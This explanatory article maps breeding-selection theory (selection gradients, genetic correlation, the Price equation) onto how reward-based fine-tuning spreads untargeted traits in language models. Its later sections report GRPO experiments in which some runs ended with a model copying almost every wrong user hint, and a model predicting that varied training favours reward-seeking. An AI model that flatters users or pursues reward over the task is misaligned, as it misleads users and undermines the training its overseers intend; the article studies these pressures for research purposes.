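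Scoring more traits can make the estimates unstable if the traits are closely correlated. Suppose that length and flattery had a correlation of 0.95 instead of 0.5, and differentials of 0.40 and 0.38. Their gradients would again be 0.4 and zero. If sampling error raised the second differential from 0.38 to 0.40, both gradients would become 0.21, and flattery would look as strongly favoured as length. With a correlation of 0.5, the same error would raise the gradient for flattery from zero to only 0.03.

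Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor, the number by which correlations with other traits multiply the variance of an estimate. It is 1.3 for two traits with a correlation of 0.5, and about 10 at 0.95. Hou and colleagues checked that it stayed below 2 for all their predictors. Sampling error also makes selection look stronger than it is when researchers average the absolute values of many gradients. Svensson reports an average of 0.16 across published studies of wild populations, but an analysis of a small subset with repeated measurements suggested that the true average could be as low as 0.05. A developer who scores fifty traits and looks only at the largest gradients should expect some to shrink in a second sample.

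A third difficulty remains even with every trait scored and unlimited data. One trait may act through another, and the regression doesn't account for this. In the example, the filter keeps longer answers more often, and adding a compliment makes an answer longer. Flattery would then help an answer pass, even though its gradient is zero. The gradient is zero because flattery makes no difference between answers of equal length.

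### Altering one trait

An experiment can answer questions that a regression cannot. Breeding males of the long-tailed widowbird, an African species, have tail feathers about half a metre long. If males with longer tails attract more mates, the tail may be the reason, or healthy males may grow longer tails and attract more mates for some other reason. In 1982 the biologist Malte Andersson cut the tails of some males and glued the pieces onto others. Svensson reports that the males with lengthened tails had higher mating success, which their original health could not explain because Andersson had chosen the length.

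Soubki and colleagues add that males with shortened tails held their territories as long as those with lengthened tails, so the advantage apparently came from female choice rather than contests between males. They also use the bird to illustrate a trait that accompanies fitness without causing it. The experiment is a poor example of this, because tail length did cause mating success, even if it didn't improve survival.

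The equivalent for a judge is to rewrite an answer so that one trait changes and the rest stay the same. But a language model asked to change one thing usually changes others. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the trait and then to change it back. It compares the rewards for the two rewrites, so both texts carry the rewriter's habits.

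One test of the method used film reviews, with typing errors added only to those that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6 with a reward model. A rewrite that began with a consonant scored −5.6, which suggests a penalty for opening vowels. But the rewriter had also corrected the typing errors, and when a second rewrite restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Across all the reviews, comparing the first rewrite with the second correctly estimated the effect of an opening vowel as near zero, while a comparison of averages and a single rewrite both found a false penalty. The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions, and that their effect on the reward adds to the effect of the trait.

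Double rewriting, when applied to several leading reward models, gave much smaller estimates of length's effect than a simple comparison of long and short answers. Part of what people call length bias may therefore come from other features of long answers. Rewriting is also cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 reviews.

Another approach is to remove the differences in length. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four language models compare summaries of 200 news articles. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. After the summarising models revised their work until nearly every summary was close to a tenth of the length of its article, the longer one won only 57%. The revision reduced the average length gap between winner and loser from 13 or 14 words to about one. One extra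 word can hardly explain the remaining advantage, so length was probably still correlated with something else that the judges favoured. The revision also changed what the summaries covered, so the drop from 74% to 57% is not purely an effect of length.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the effects of length and content by padding answers with filler in one test and cutting them short in another. A judge that responds only to quality should reject the padding and still prefer the complete answer to the shortened one. Claude came closest, scoring −0.12 for padded answers, where zero means no preference, and choosing the complete answer 96% of the time. Three other judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time but also favoured padding, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44, so length affected their choices independently of content.

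### Changing the filter

A developer who knows that length is the favoured trait can subtract a penalty for length from the reward. In the worked example, a penalty that cancelled the gradient for length would also reduce the differential for flattery to zero. A larger penalty would make the gradient negative, and the filter would then carry along whatever traits are common in short answers.

Lamparth and colleagues observed a side effect of this kind. They trained a three-billion-parameter model using GRPO and a reward model, with and without a length penalty. At the highest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from zero to one, while its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training changed neither confidence nor accuracy. The penalty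 probably raised confidence by discouraging expressions of doubt, which take up words. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

A formula of the same form as β = P⁻¹s can also estimate how far a reward depends on each feature. The result depends on the set of answers as well as on the reward. A correction that removes the influence of length in one set may leave some of it, or reverse it, in the answers the model writes after training. A developer therefore must re-estimate the gradients each round.

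### Selection without inheritance

Lande and Arnold deliberately kept selection separate from inheritance, so that biologists could measure selection without knowing how traits are inherited. Stinchcombe, Simonsen and Blows (2014) describe a trade-off between selection gradients and the genetic covariance between a trait and fitness. Gradients separate direct from indirect selection, but only among the measured traits. The genetic covariance does not depend on having measured every relevant trait, but it cannot separate the two kinds of selection.

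The gradients show which traits the filter favours, but not how much of each trait training passes on. In the worked example, the gradient is 0.4 for length and zero for flattery, but a model that copied the kept answers perfectly would become 0.2 standard deviations more flattering. If training passed on length but not the flattery that came with it, flattery would not change, even though the gradients would be the same. To forecast the response, Δz = Gβ, a developer also needs the G matrix.

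## Genetic correlation and its counterpart in a language model

Cows on good pasture may be both heavier and better milkers than other cows, but their calves don't inherit the pasture. To predict how selection for weight will change milk yield, a breeder needs to know how closely the inherited parts of the two traits go together. Breeders call the part of an animal's score that its offspring inherit on average, written g in the breeder's equation, its breeding value. The genetic correlation, r_g, is the correlation between the breeding values for two traits:

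r_g = Cov(g₁, g₂) ÷ √(Var(g₁) × Var(g₂)).

A genetic correlation between two traits can arise because one gene affects both, which geneticists call pleiotropy. It can also arise because separate genes for the two traits tend to occur in the same animals, for example when they lie close together on a chromosome. Chromosomes swap segments in every generation, which gradually separates such genes. Bohren, Hill and Robertson (1966) point out in *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* that this second kind of correlation therefore has less effect over many generations than pleiotropy.

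### The correlated response

A correlated response is the change that selection on one trait produces in another. If a breeder selects only on trait 1, the predicted change in trait 2 is

CR₂ = i × h₁ × h₂ × r_g × σ₂,

where i is the selection intensity, h₁ and h₂ are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ₂ is the standard deviation of trait 2. The formula resembles the one for the selection differential, S = i × r × σ, with h₁h₂r_g in place of the observed correlation r. It also implies a symmetry. When both traits are in standard deviations, selection on trait 1 should at first change trait 2 as much as equally strong selection on trait 2 changes trait 1.

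Breeders use Russell Lande's equation, Δz = Gβ, for selection on several traits at once. The G matrix contains the variances and covariances of the breeding values, just as the P matrix contains those of the observed scores. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) splits each trait's predicted change into a direct part, Gᵢᵢβᵢ, and an indirect part, the sum of Gᵢⱼβⱼ over the other traits.

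In the length and flattery example, the selection gradient is 0.4 for length and zero for flattery, so flattery can change only through its genetic covariance with length. The table shows three possible G matrices for the same filter and the same kept answers, which are 0.4 standard deviations longer and 0.2 more flattering than average.

| Inherited variance of each trait | Inherited covariance | Genetic correlation | Change in length | Change in flattery |
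|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (G equals P) | 0.5 | 0.50 | +0.40 | +0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.33 | +0.12 | −0.04 |

In the last row, the model becomes less flattering even though the filter keeps the more flattering answers. This can happen only if the traits are weakly inherited. The observed covariance is 0.5, so the parts of the traits that are not inherited must have a covariance of 0.6. Each of those parts must then have a variance of at least 0.6, which leaves at most 0.4 of each trait's variance for the inherited part.

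Reversals of this kind also occur in predictions for real crops. In *The influence of genetic architecture on responses to selection under drought*, a study of rice, direct selection under drought favoured lighter seeds. Indirect selection through other traits favoured heavier seeds, strongly enough that seed weight was predicted to increase in both varietal groups.

### Predictions and outcomes in breeding experiments

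*Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* (Le Rouzic, Renneville and colleagues, 2020) summarises how well quantitative genetics has predicted the results of selection experiments. The theory's predictions are convincing for the short-term response of a single selected trait, at least qualitatively correct for correlated responses, and less consistent when selection acts on several traits.

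Some correlated responses have closely matched predictions. Bohren and colleagues cite an experiment on wing and thorax length in fruit flies, in which the genetic correlation estimated beforehand agreed well with the one found later through selection. *Eleven generations of selection for the duration of fertility*, on ducks, reports a change of 4.45 in one correlated trait against a prediction of 4.53. This is a weaker test because the prediction used records from the experiment itself.

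Zu and colleagues tested the equation on fast-growing *Brassica rapa* plants. They bred one line for tallness and another for shortness, and measured three flower dimensions and twelve scent compounds. All of these had positive genetic correlations with height, so they should have increased in the tall line and decreased in the short one. Most of the scent compounds did, although about half of the predicted changes were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. But flower size increased in the short line and hardly changed in the tall one. When selection came from bumblebees pollinating the plants, nine of the twelve scent compounds changed roughly as predicted. When it came from hoverflies, only one compound had a clear prediction that matched the outcome.

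Le Rouzic and colleagues found a worse mismatch in medaka, a small Japanese fish. For six generations they bred from the largest fish in one line and the smallest in another, and excluded fish that were still immature at 75 days. Large size and early maturity had a strong positive genetic correlation, so the large line should have evolved to mature earlier than the small line, but it evolved to mature later. Neither chance nor errors in the G matrix could explain the result.

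Even when predictions hold, they may be too imprecise to be very useful. Pelabon, Albertsen and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative assessment of observed versus predicted responses to selection*, calculated the uncertainty in the predictions for an experiment on a flowering vine. Direct and indirect responses stayed within the prediction intervals, but the intervals were wide and the responses were smaller than predicted. Genetic drift was probably the largest source of uncertainty.

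Bohren and colleagues explain why correlated responses are harder to predict than direct ones. A trait's genetic variance is a sum of positive contributions from many genes, but a genetic covariance may be the difference between the contributions of genes that push two traits in the same direction and those of genes that push them in opposite directions. Small shifts in how common these genes are can then change the covariance by a large proportion or reverse its sign. In one of their computer simulations, nine generations of selection on one trait gave a genetic correlation of about 0.25, and selection on the other gave about −0.25, from the same starting population.

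These experiments give a developer more reason to trust forecasts of a trait's direction over a few rounds than forecasts of the size of the change. They also test such forecasts harder than most filters would, because the breeders had to estimate G from limited numbers of relatives.

### The farm foxes

The best-known example of a correlated response comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He bred silver foxes only for tameness, starting with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation became parents. Within a few generations, some of the foxes had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Soubki and colleagues use the foxes to illustrate how training for one behaviour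 may also produce others.

*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) disputes that selection for tameness produced these traits. The foxes descended from animals that farmers on Prince Edward Island, Canada, had bred in captivity since the late 1800s. Those farmers had deliberately selected for white spotting, and photographs show that some of their foxes were already friendly and at least one had a floppy ear.

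The published frequencies are also less striking than the usual story.

| Trait | Foxes bred for tameness | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

The age of the traits is weak evidence against a genetic correlation. Lande's equation describes selection on existing variation, so some animals must already have a trait before a correlated response can make it more common. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports a similar reply from the archaeologist Melinda Zeder, who argued that the presence of such traits in the founders cannot refute a link between them and domestication. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, another reply, accepts some of Lord and colleagues' points about the foxes' origin but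 calls their criteria too restrictive.

Chance is a more serious objection. The population passed through at least three bottlenecks: when the Canadian farms began, when Russia imported the foxes and when Belyaev chose his founders. Lord and colleagues argue that in such small populations, even large genetic differences between the selected and unselected foxes could have arisen by chance. To limit this, the experimenters occasionally crossed their foxes with foxes from other farms, which would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

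If tameness and spotting share genes, tamer foxes within the selected population should be more likely to have spots. Lord and colleagues found no published data on this. In rats bred for tameness, gene mapping showed no association between white spotting and reduced fear. Several traits changed in the foxes during selection for tameness, but this does not establish that a genetic correlation caused all of the changes.

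To avoid both gaps in the evidence, a developer can score individual answers from the original model to check whether the two traits are correlated, and repeat the round with new random samples to check whether the same trait shifts each time.

### Observed correlations as a substitute

Estimating genetic correlations takes large samples of related animals or of genetic data. In 1988 the biologist James Cheverud proposed using observed correlations instead, a proposal that became known as Cheverud's conjecture. Whether it works depends on how the observed correlation, r, comes about:

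r = h₁h₂ × r_g + √((1 − h₁²)(1 − h₂²)) × r_e.

Here r_e is the correlation between the parts of the traits that are not inherited. If both heritabilities are 0.2, the formula becomes r = 0.2 × r_g + 0.8 × r_e, so the observed correlation mostly reflects the environment. It can still match the genetic correlation if r_e and r_g are similar. Cheverud thought they usually are, because environmental influences tend to act through the same biological pathways as genes.

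Sodini, Kemper and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations*, ran a large test using data on 108,035 people in the UK Biobank, a British medical database. They split the sample in half and compared the observed correlations among 17 traits in one half with the genetic correlations in the other. The two sets had a correlation of 0.97, and 0.96 when the halves were swapped. The average gap between an observed correlation and the genetic one was 0.06, and the largest was 0.24. Average heritability was only 0.20, so the match was not simply due to genes dominating the traits. The environmental correlations also resembled the genetic ones, as Cheverud had expected.

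Other tests have been less favourable to the conjecture. Sodini and colleagues describe a 2011 analysis of animal behaviour by Dochtermann, in which the observed and genetic correlations had a correlation of 0.86 but differed by 0.27 on average. The observed correlation reliably predicted the direction of the genetic correlation but was poor at predicting its size. *Genomic Heritabilities and Correlations of 17 Traits Related to Obesity*, a study of a Japanese population, found that for each of the three least heritable traits, the observed and genetic correlations with at least one other trait differed by more than 0.3. Some of the gaps in smaller studies come from error in estimating the genetic correlation, so the conjecture may be more accurate than they suggest. But environmental effects can also hide a trade-off. *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic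 correlations* cites a case in which they masked genetic constraints between development time and lifespan.

Equal genetic and phenotypic correlations would not make G equal to P, because the covariances in G also depend on heritability. If length and flattery had a genetic correlation of 0.5 and each had a heritability of 0.6, their inherited covariance would be 0.3, and flattery would rise by 0.12 rather than 0.20.

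### What G means for a language model

Breeders estimate G by comparing relatives, but a language model's outputs have no pedigree. They all come from one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the differences between them, like those between clones, are not heritable in the strict genetic sense.

One way to define G anyway is to assume that the trained model exactly reproduces the distribution of the kept answers on the same prompts. Each answer then passes on its whole score for every trait, so the breeding values are the scores themselves and G equals P. Lande's equation becomes Δz = Pβ, which is the selection differential, so a developer can forecast the change in the traits without knowing G or β.

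Real fine-tuning often stops well short of exact imitation. It also changes weights that all outputs share, so making one answer more likely changes the probabilities of many others. This suggests defining an output's breeding value instead as the change in the trait level that training on it would cause. The derivation below has no published source, but each step is standard calculus.

### A breeding value for an output

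Suppose that a developer samples outputs from the model, filters them and takes one small training step. Let w(y) be the relative weight that the filter gives to output y, with an average of one, and let η be the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The derivation uses two gradients, which are lists with one entry for each of the model's weights:

- v shows how much the trait level T rises when each weight increases slightly.
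- u(y) shows how much the logarithm of output y's probability rises when each weight increases slightly.

Their inner product, a(y) = v · u(y), multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. It is positive if the weight changes that make y more likely also raise the trait level.

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| Change in weights = η E[w(y) u(y)] | training makes each output more likely in proportion to its weight |
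| Change in T ≈ v · η E[w(y) u(y)] | for a small step, multiply the gradient of T by the change in weights |
| = η E[w(y) a(y)] | because a(y) = v · u(y) |
| = η Cov(w, a(y)) | because a(y) averages zero over the model's own outputs |

The last step holds because probabilities add up to one, so u(y) averages exactly zero when weighted by the model's own probabilities. The result has the same form as the breeder's R = Cov(w, g), with η × a(y) in place of the breeding value g.

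Suppose a model has a single weight θ and sounds confident with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−θ). When θ is zero, this probability is 50%, v is 0.25, and u is +0.5 for a confident output and −0.5 for any other, so a is +0.125 or −0.125. If 70% of the kept outputs sound confident, confident outputs have an average relative weight of 1.4 and the others 0.6, and the covariance between relative weight and a is 0.05. With a learning rate of 1, one step raises confident tone from 50% to about 55%, and this rise is about a quarter of the 20-point selection differential. More steps on the same kept outputs would bring the model closer to 70%, so the realised heritability depends on how long training lasts, unlike heritability in cattle.

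If nothing is filtered out, w is one for every output and its covariance with a(y) is zero. Training on unfiltered samples of the model's own text therefore has no expected first-order effect on any trait. Each batch will still push the trait level slightly up or down by chance, which is random drift. Larger steps also have effects that this approximation leaves out.

The same reasoning applies to each prompt separately, because u(y) averages to zero over the answers to any one prompt. When an easy prompt has many kept answers, the differences between its kept and rejected answers have more influence, but overrepresentation alone does not shift a trait.

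Ordinary training choices can invalidate the zero result. Developers often sample with settings that favour the model's most likely words, so the samples no longer follow the probabilities that the derivation assumes. A training program may also average the loss over the words of each answer instead of summing it, which weights each answer in inverse proportion to its length. A small training step then raises the average of one divided by length, which usually makes answers shorter even though no filter has rejected anything. Training a control model on a random selection of its own answers would reveal both effects.

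Research on learning dynamics, which studies how training on one example changes a model's behaviour on others, also commonly uses inner products of gradients. Data attribution, which tries to identify the training examples behind a given behaviour, uses them too. The breeding comparison adds the covariance with the filter's weight, which separates what the filter selects from what training would do to the trait.

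### The G matrix as a set of angles

With several traits, each output has an a(y) for every trait. Replacing w in the covariance with the Lande–Arnold regression gives Lande's equation again, with

Gᵢⱼ = η × vᵢ · vⱼ,

provided that training and testing use the same distribution of prompts. The covariance between length and flattery in G is then the inner product of their two gradients, and the genetic correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. If the weight changes that lengthen answers also tend to make them more flattering, the correlation is positive. It can be negative even when long answers are currently the more flattering ones.

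This version of G is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction as the breeders' formula. If both traits are measured in standard deviations, a mild filter for length should change flattery as much as an equally strong filter for flattery changes length. A developer could test this with two short training runs.

The regression leaves out whatever the filter rewards besides the measured traits. If that remainder covaries with a(y) for flattery, flattery will change by an extra amount that η Cov(w, a(y)) includes but Gβ does not. An output can have a high a(y) for flattery without being flattering itself. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that shows no sign of it, would be an extreme case.

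The training algorithm also matters because it sets the metric, Frank's term for the matrix that rescales a learning step. Adam, for example, adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. With a fixed metric M, the inner product vᵢ · vⱼ becomes vᵢ · Mvⱼ, so two algorithms could produce different correlated responses from the same kept answers.

The two definitions of G agree under the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the model's probabilities rather than its weights. Frank credits this method to Shun-ichi Amari. If a model could also adjust the probability of every output independently, G would equal η × P, and each trait would move by the same fraction of its selection differential. Neither condition holds in ordinary fine-tuning, so Cheverud's conjecture for language models is an empirical claim about how closely the angles between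 trait gradients match the correlations between trait scores.

### Recombination, individuals and prompts

Sexual reproduction gives each lamb a new mixture of its parents' genes, so an unwanted correlation between separate genes may break up without the breeder's help. Fine-tuning, by contrast, trains on whole answers, in which length and flattery occur together. The trained model may write long answers without compliments, but there is no equivalent of the laws of inheritance to predict how often. A developer who wants to separate the traits has to select for long answers without flattery.

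A breeding value also belongs to an individual animal, and a breeder can estimate a bull's breeding value by mating him with many cows and measuring the calves. An output's a(y), by contrast, depends on the model's current weights, so the same output can have a different value in another model, or in the same model after an update. The contributions of different outputs add up only when the update is small.

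Having one model instead of a population is less of a problem. Frank begins with a population of alternative parameter values and shrinks the differences between them until one set remains. The regression slopes then become ordinary gradients, and the update equation keeps its form. In the derivation of a(y), the population consists of outputs rather than models, so one set of weights is enough from the start.

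The largest difference from breeding is that training on answers to some prompts changes answers to others. Suppose the single weight θ also controls confident tone on medical questions, and the developer filters only answers to mathematics questions. One training step would raise confident tone by five points on both, even though the training set contains no medical answers and so has no selection differential for them. In a real model, the effect on medical answers could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction, depending on the angle between the two gradients.

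Breeders can treat the same measurement in two environments as two traits with a genetic correlation between them, as Bohren and colleagues do. They describe an experiment by Douglas Falconer, who selected one line of mice for growth on a good diet and another for growth on a poor diet, then measured how each line grew on the other diet. For the first four generations, the estimates of the genetic correlation from the two lines were nearly equal, at 0.67 and 0.65. From the fifth to the thirteenth, they were 1.25 and −0.02. A developer could likewise treat confident tone on mathematics and on medicine as separate traits, and measure how much selecting for one changes the other. Falconer's results suggest that such a measurement may be useful for a few rounds of selection and badly wrong after that.

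## Tests of the equations over single training steps

Soubki and colleagues tested the Price equation on models during GRPO training. They scored traits that played no part in the reward and, for each update, compared the measured change in a trait's level with the change the Price equation gives. They measured the change by sampling answers before and after the update. For the Price equation, they weighted each output by its probability after the update divided by its probability before.

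### Estimating the change from probability ratios

To find the weights, Soubki and colleagues sampled answers from the model before an update. They ran each answer through the model as it was before and after the update, and added up the log probabilities each version gave to the answer's tokens. The logarithm of the weight is the sum after the update minus the sum before it. If the sum is −42.0 before the update and −41.8 after it, the answer has become e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 times as likely. The covariance of these weights with the trait scores estimates the change in the trait level.

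If the sample contained every possible answer, the two figures would match, because the Price equation is an identity. With a few hundred answers they can differ by chance, especially after a large update, when a handful of answers may become many times more likely and dominate the covariance. The usual measure of this problem is the effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw². It equals the number of answers if all the weights w are the same, and approaches one if a single answer far outweighs the rest.

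After a small update, the covariance is more precise than the difference between two new samples, because it compares both versions of the model on the same answers and much of the sampling error cancels out. In one of the experiments below, 512 answers had an effective sample size of about 460 for most updates. For a trait that half of the answers show, the standard error is then roughly 0.7 percentage points for the covariance, compared with 3.1 for the difference between two new samples of 512. The covariance loses this advantage once the effective sample size falls below about a third of the sample.

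### A table of 8,192 answers

The simplest experiment replaces the language model with a table of 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, all equally likely at first. Every answer has a hidden quality, drawn at random from a normal distribution, and only quality affects its chance of earning a reward. Every answer also either has a trait or lacks it. It has the trait if

γ × quality + √(1 − γ²) × noise

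exceeds a threshold. The threshold sets how common the trait is. The number γ, between −1 and 1, sets how closely the trait goes with quality. At zero they are unrelated, and above zero better answers have the trait more often.

GRPO then ran for 2,000 updates, each with 64 prompts and eight sampled answers per prompt. The trait became more common when γ was positive and less common when it was negative, although the rewards were the same in every case. A trait cannot spread if no answer has it, whatever the value of γ.

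With so few answers, Soubki and colleagues could calculate both sides of the Price equation exactly, and the two sides agreed, as they must. When they estimated the total change by the end of training from samples, the estimate was within 0.0052 of the true value with at least 64 samples per update, but was off by as much as 0.0244 with fewer.

The table is a clean example of a trait that selection carries along, because the trait has no effect on reward once quality is fixed. It is also simpler than a language model, whose answers all depend on the same parameters, because raising the probability of one answer in the table lowers only the probabilities of other answers to the same prompt. At the start, when all the probabilities are equal, every trait therefore moves in proportion to its covariance with the GRPO weights, and a developer would not need a separate G matrix.

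### Copying a user's hint

The sycophancy experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. The model answered arithmetic questions, such as (36 + 22) × 6, by choosing from four options. Before each question, a line of text reported that a user had suggested one of the options. Only correct answers earned a reward. The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and control runs had no suggestion. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates.

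To measure sycophancy, Soubki and colleagues asked the model each of 512 test questions twice, with a hint suggesting a different wrong option each time. The score is the share of answers that chose the first wrong option when the hint suggested it, minus the share that chose it when the hint suggested the other one. If a model chooses B 40% of the time when the user suggests B, and 10% of the time when the user suggests D, its score is 0.30. A model that ignores hints scores zero even if it tends to choose B, and a model that always copies the hint scores one.

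| Hints correct in training | Runs that ended up copying almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| No hints | 0 of 3 |
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

In all six conditions, the final Price estimate, averaged over the three runs, was within 0.016 of the measured change in sycophancy.

Despite this close match, a developer could not have used the Price estimate to predict whether a run would end in near-total copying. Of the nine runs with hints that were right at least half the time, five ended that way and four did not, although runs in the same condition had the same starting model, reward and hint accuracy. The estimate could match either outcome because it uses the model that each update has already produced.

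One plausible explanation for the different outcomes under identical conditions is that they depend on whether the model learns arithmetic before copying spreads. If hints are right 75% of the time, copying them produces more correct answers than calculating until the model's own arithmetic is right more than 75% of the time. The model can learn to do much better than that, since the control runs ended with 99% of the test questions correct when there was no hint. Learning arithmetic early removes the advantage of copying, but if copying spreads first, there are fewer calculations for training to reinforce. The experiment did not test this explanation.

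Soubki and colleagues call a trait a "hitchhiker" if the reward does not explicitly target it and its average covariance with the weights over a run is not zero. For a trait of the text itself, these covariances add up to the change in the trait's level, so any untargeted trait that changes at all counts as a hitchhiker, even if it changed by chance.

Copying also differs from the trait in the table because it affects the reward. A copied hint produces the right answer whenever the hint is right, so training favoured copying. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than a random guess, and the runs with such hints did not end in copying. A developer could therefore discourage copying by changing the hints in the training prompts, without changing the reward.

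### Features inside the model

The third experiment tracked traits of the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activity in one layer of a model into thousands of features, each tending to respond to a particular kind of text. Soubki and colleagues used one with 32,768 features, attached to layer 12 of Qwen3.5-2B-Base. An answer's trait score was the highest value a feature reached at any token in the answer.

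They first sampled eight answers to each of 300 grade-school maths problems and calculated how strongly each feature correlated with correctness. From the features active in at least 10% of answers, they chose the five with the strongest positive correlations (about 0.26), the five with the strongest negative ones (about −0.38) and five with correlations near zero. They then trained the model for 20 updates, with correctness as the reward.

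This kind of score is computed from the model's own activity, which training changes, so the same text could score 0.4 before an update and 0.5 after it. Measures of length or tone don't have this problem. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the transmission term. Soubki and colleagues removed it by training only the layers after layer 12. Each text then kept the same score throughout, so a trait level could change only if the model wrote different answers.

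Across the ten features with non-zero correlations, the Price estimates for single updates correlated at 0.98 with the measured changes. The slope of the estimates against the measured changes was 1.02, where 1 means that the sizes match. Without the first three updates, when the features changed most, the correlation was 0.97 and the slope was 1.11.

Features that initially correlated positively with correctness generally rose, those that correlated negatively generally fell, and neutral ones mostly stayed near their starting levels. Most of the change happened within the first three to five updates, although the share of correct answers in training kept rising and eventually reached 63%, up from 16% at the start.

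In further runs, Soubki and colleagues trained all the layers, so the score of a fixed text could change. They used new samples to separate the two terms for the first three updates. The selection term is the old model's scores for the new answers minus its scores for the old answers. The transmission term is the new model's scores for the new answers minus the old model's scores for those same answers. The table shows four of the features in one run.

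| Feature | Initial correlation with correctness | Selection | Transmission | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30882 | +0.26 | +0.43 | +0.06 | +0.49 |
| 27505 | +0.26 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.05 |
| 22348 | −0.37 | −0.83 | −0.02 | −0.85 |
| 22996 | +0.01 | −0.14 | +0.02 | −0.12 |

Features 30882 and 27505 had almost the same correlation with correctness, but selection moved one of them more than four times as far as the other. Some of this gap may be due to units, because the comparison does not put the features on a common scale, and the breeders' formula S = i × r × σ implies that a trait with a wider spread moves further at the same correlation. Units cannot explain why selection moved feature 22996 down by 0.14 in this run, because that feature's correlation was close to zero. In another run, selection moved it down by only 0.04.

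Feature 27505 went down in all three runs even though selection favoured it. The answers that became more common scored higher on this feature, but the trained model gave the same texts lower scores than the original model had. Transmission was on average 55% as large as the total change for the five features with positive initial correlations, but only 2% as large for the five with negative correlations.

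The same confusion can affect an ordinary trait if the model in training also does the scoring. Suppose each new version of a model judges how flattering its own answers are. If the scores fall, the answers may be less flattering, or the judge may have become more lenient. Scoring every round with one fixed judge avoids the problem.

In these runs, the probability ratios were unreliable when applied across the first three updates together, where the effective sample size was between 6 and 12 out of 512. The estimates still had the right signs for feature 27505, but in one run the estimated selection on feature 22996 was +0.01, while the new samples gave −0.04.

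### What the agreement establishes

The correlation of 0.98 mainly confirms that a few hundred answers are enough to estimate the terms of the Price equation when updates are small. The equation is an identity, which Soubki and colleagues themselves present as a form of accounting, so no result could have counted against it, and the correlation is less impressive than it would be for a theory that could have been wrong. A mismatch would have been a sign of too few samples, a programming error or a score that had changed unnoticed.

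The link between initial correlation and direction is better evidence that the direction can be predicted, because a developer can measure the correlation before training. But the ten features had some of the strongest correlations among thousands of candidates, which makes their direction unusually easy to predict. Soubki and colleagues also did not identify what the features represent. A maximum tends to be higher over many tokens than over few, so some features may partly track answer length.

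They say that a forecast would need a closure, a physics term for an assumption that makes a set of equations solvable by expressing unknown quantities in terms of known ones. Here the unknown quantities are the covariances at later updates. Breeders use a closure when they assume that the G matrix stays constant over several generations. Reflection AI has forecast whole training runs using another closure, a growth equation from population genetics.

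### From accounting to training pressures

A probability ratio shows that an answer has become more likely, but not why. The behavioural selection model's explanation is that a pattern of reasoning gains influence in training if it leads to behaviour that the training process reinforces. *Physics of RL* calls this the simplest hypothesis about why training might produce particular kinds of reasoning and turns it into a small mathematical model.

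The example in *Physics of RL* is reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward instead of only about the task. Each attempt at a task either involves reward-seeking or does not. If a share p of attempts involve it, the pressure in its favour is

p × (1 − p) × (average reward with it − average reward without it).

This is the covariance between reward and a yes-or-no trait. In the example of 1,000 answers, half sounded confident, and 70% of these were correct, compared with 30% of the others. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.10, the same covariance as before. If only 1% of the answers had sounded confident, the same difference in accuracy would have given 0.004, so a rare trait spreads slowly at first even if it helps a lot.

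The model adds two features that the Price equation leaves out. Attempts of both kinds become more successful with practice, and what a model learns in one training environment may transfer to others. If a run of 1,000 updates uses a single environment, every update can improve the methods that work there. If the updates are split evenly across 100 environments, methods specific to one environment get only ten updates, while a habit that transfers everywhere still benefits from all 1,000.

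*Physics of RL* therefore predicts that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to take over. The relationship is close to a straight line on log-log axes, so making reward-seeking ten times rarer multiplies the number of environments needed by a roughly constant factor. This prediction assumes that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as more specialised skills. In breeding terms, transfer is the genetic covariance of a trait across two environments, such as the good and poor diets of Falconer's mice. If the covariance is small or negative, more variety may not help the trait.

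*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops this approach into a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published it on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The aim is to measure the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, because arguments about them have so far been mostly qualitative. The co-authors report that the framework held up in tests on different reinforcement learning pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking.

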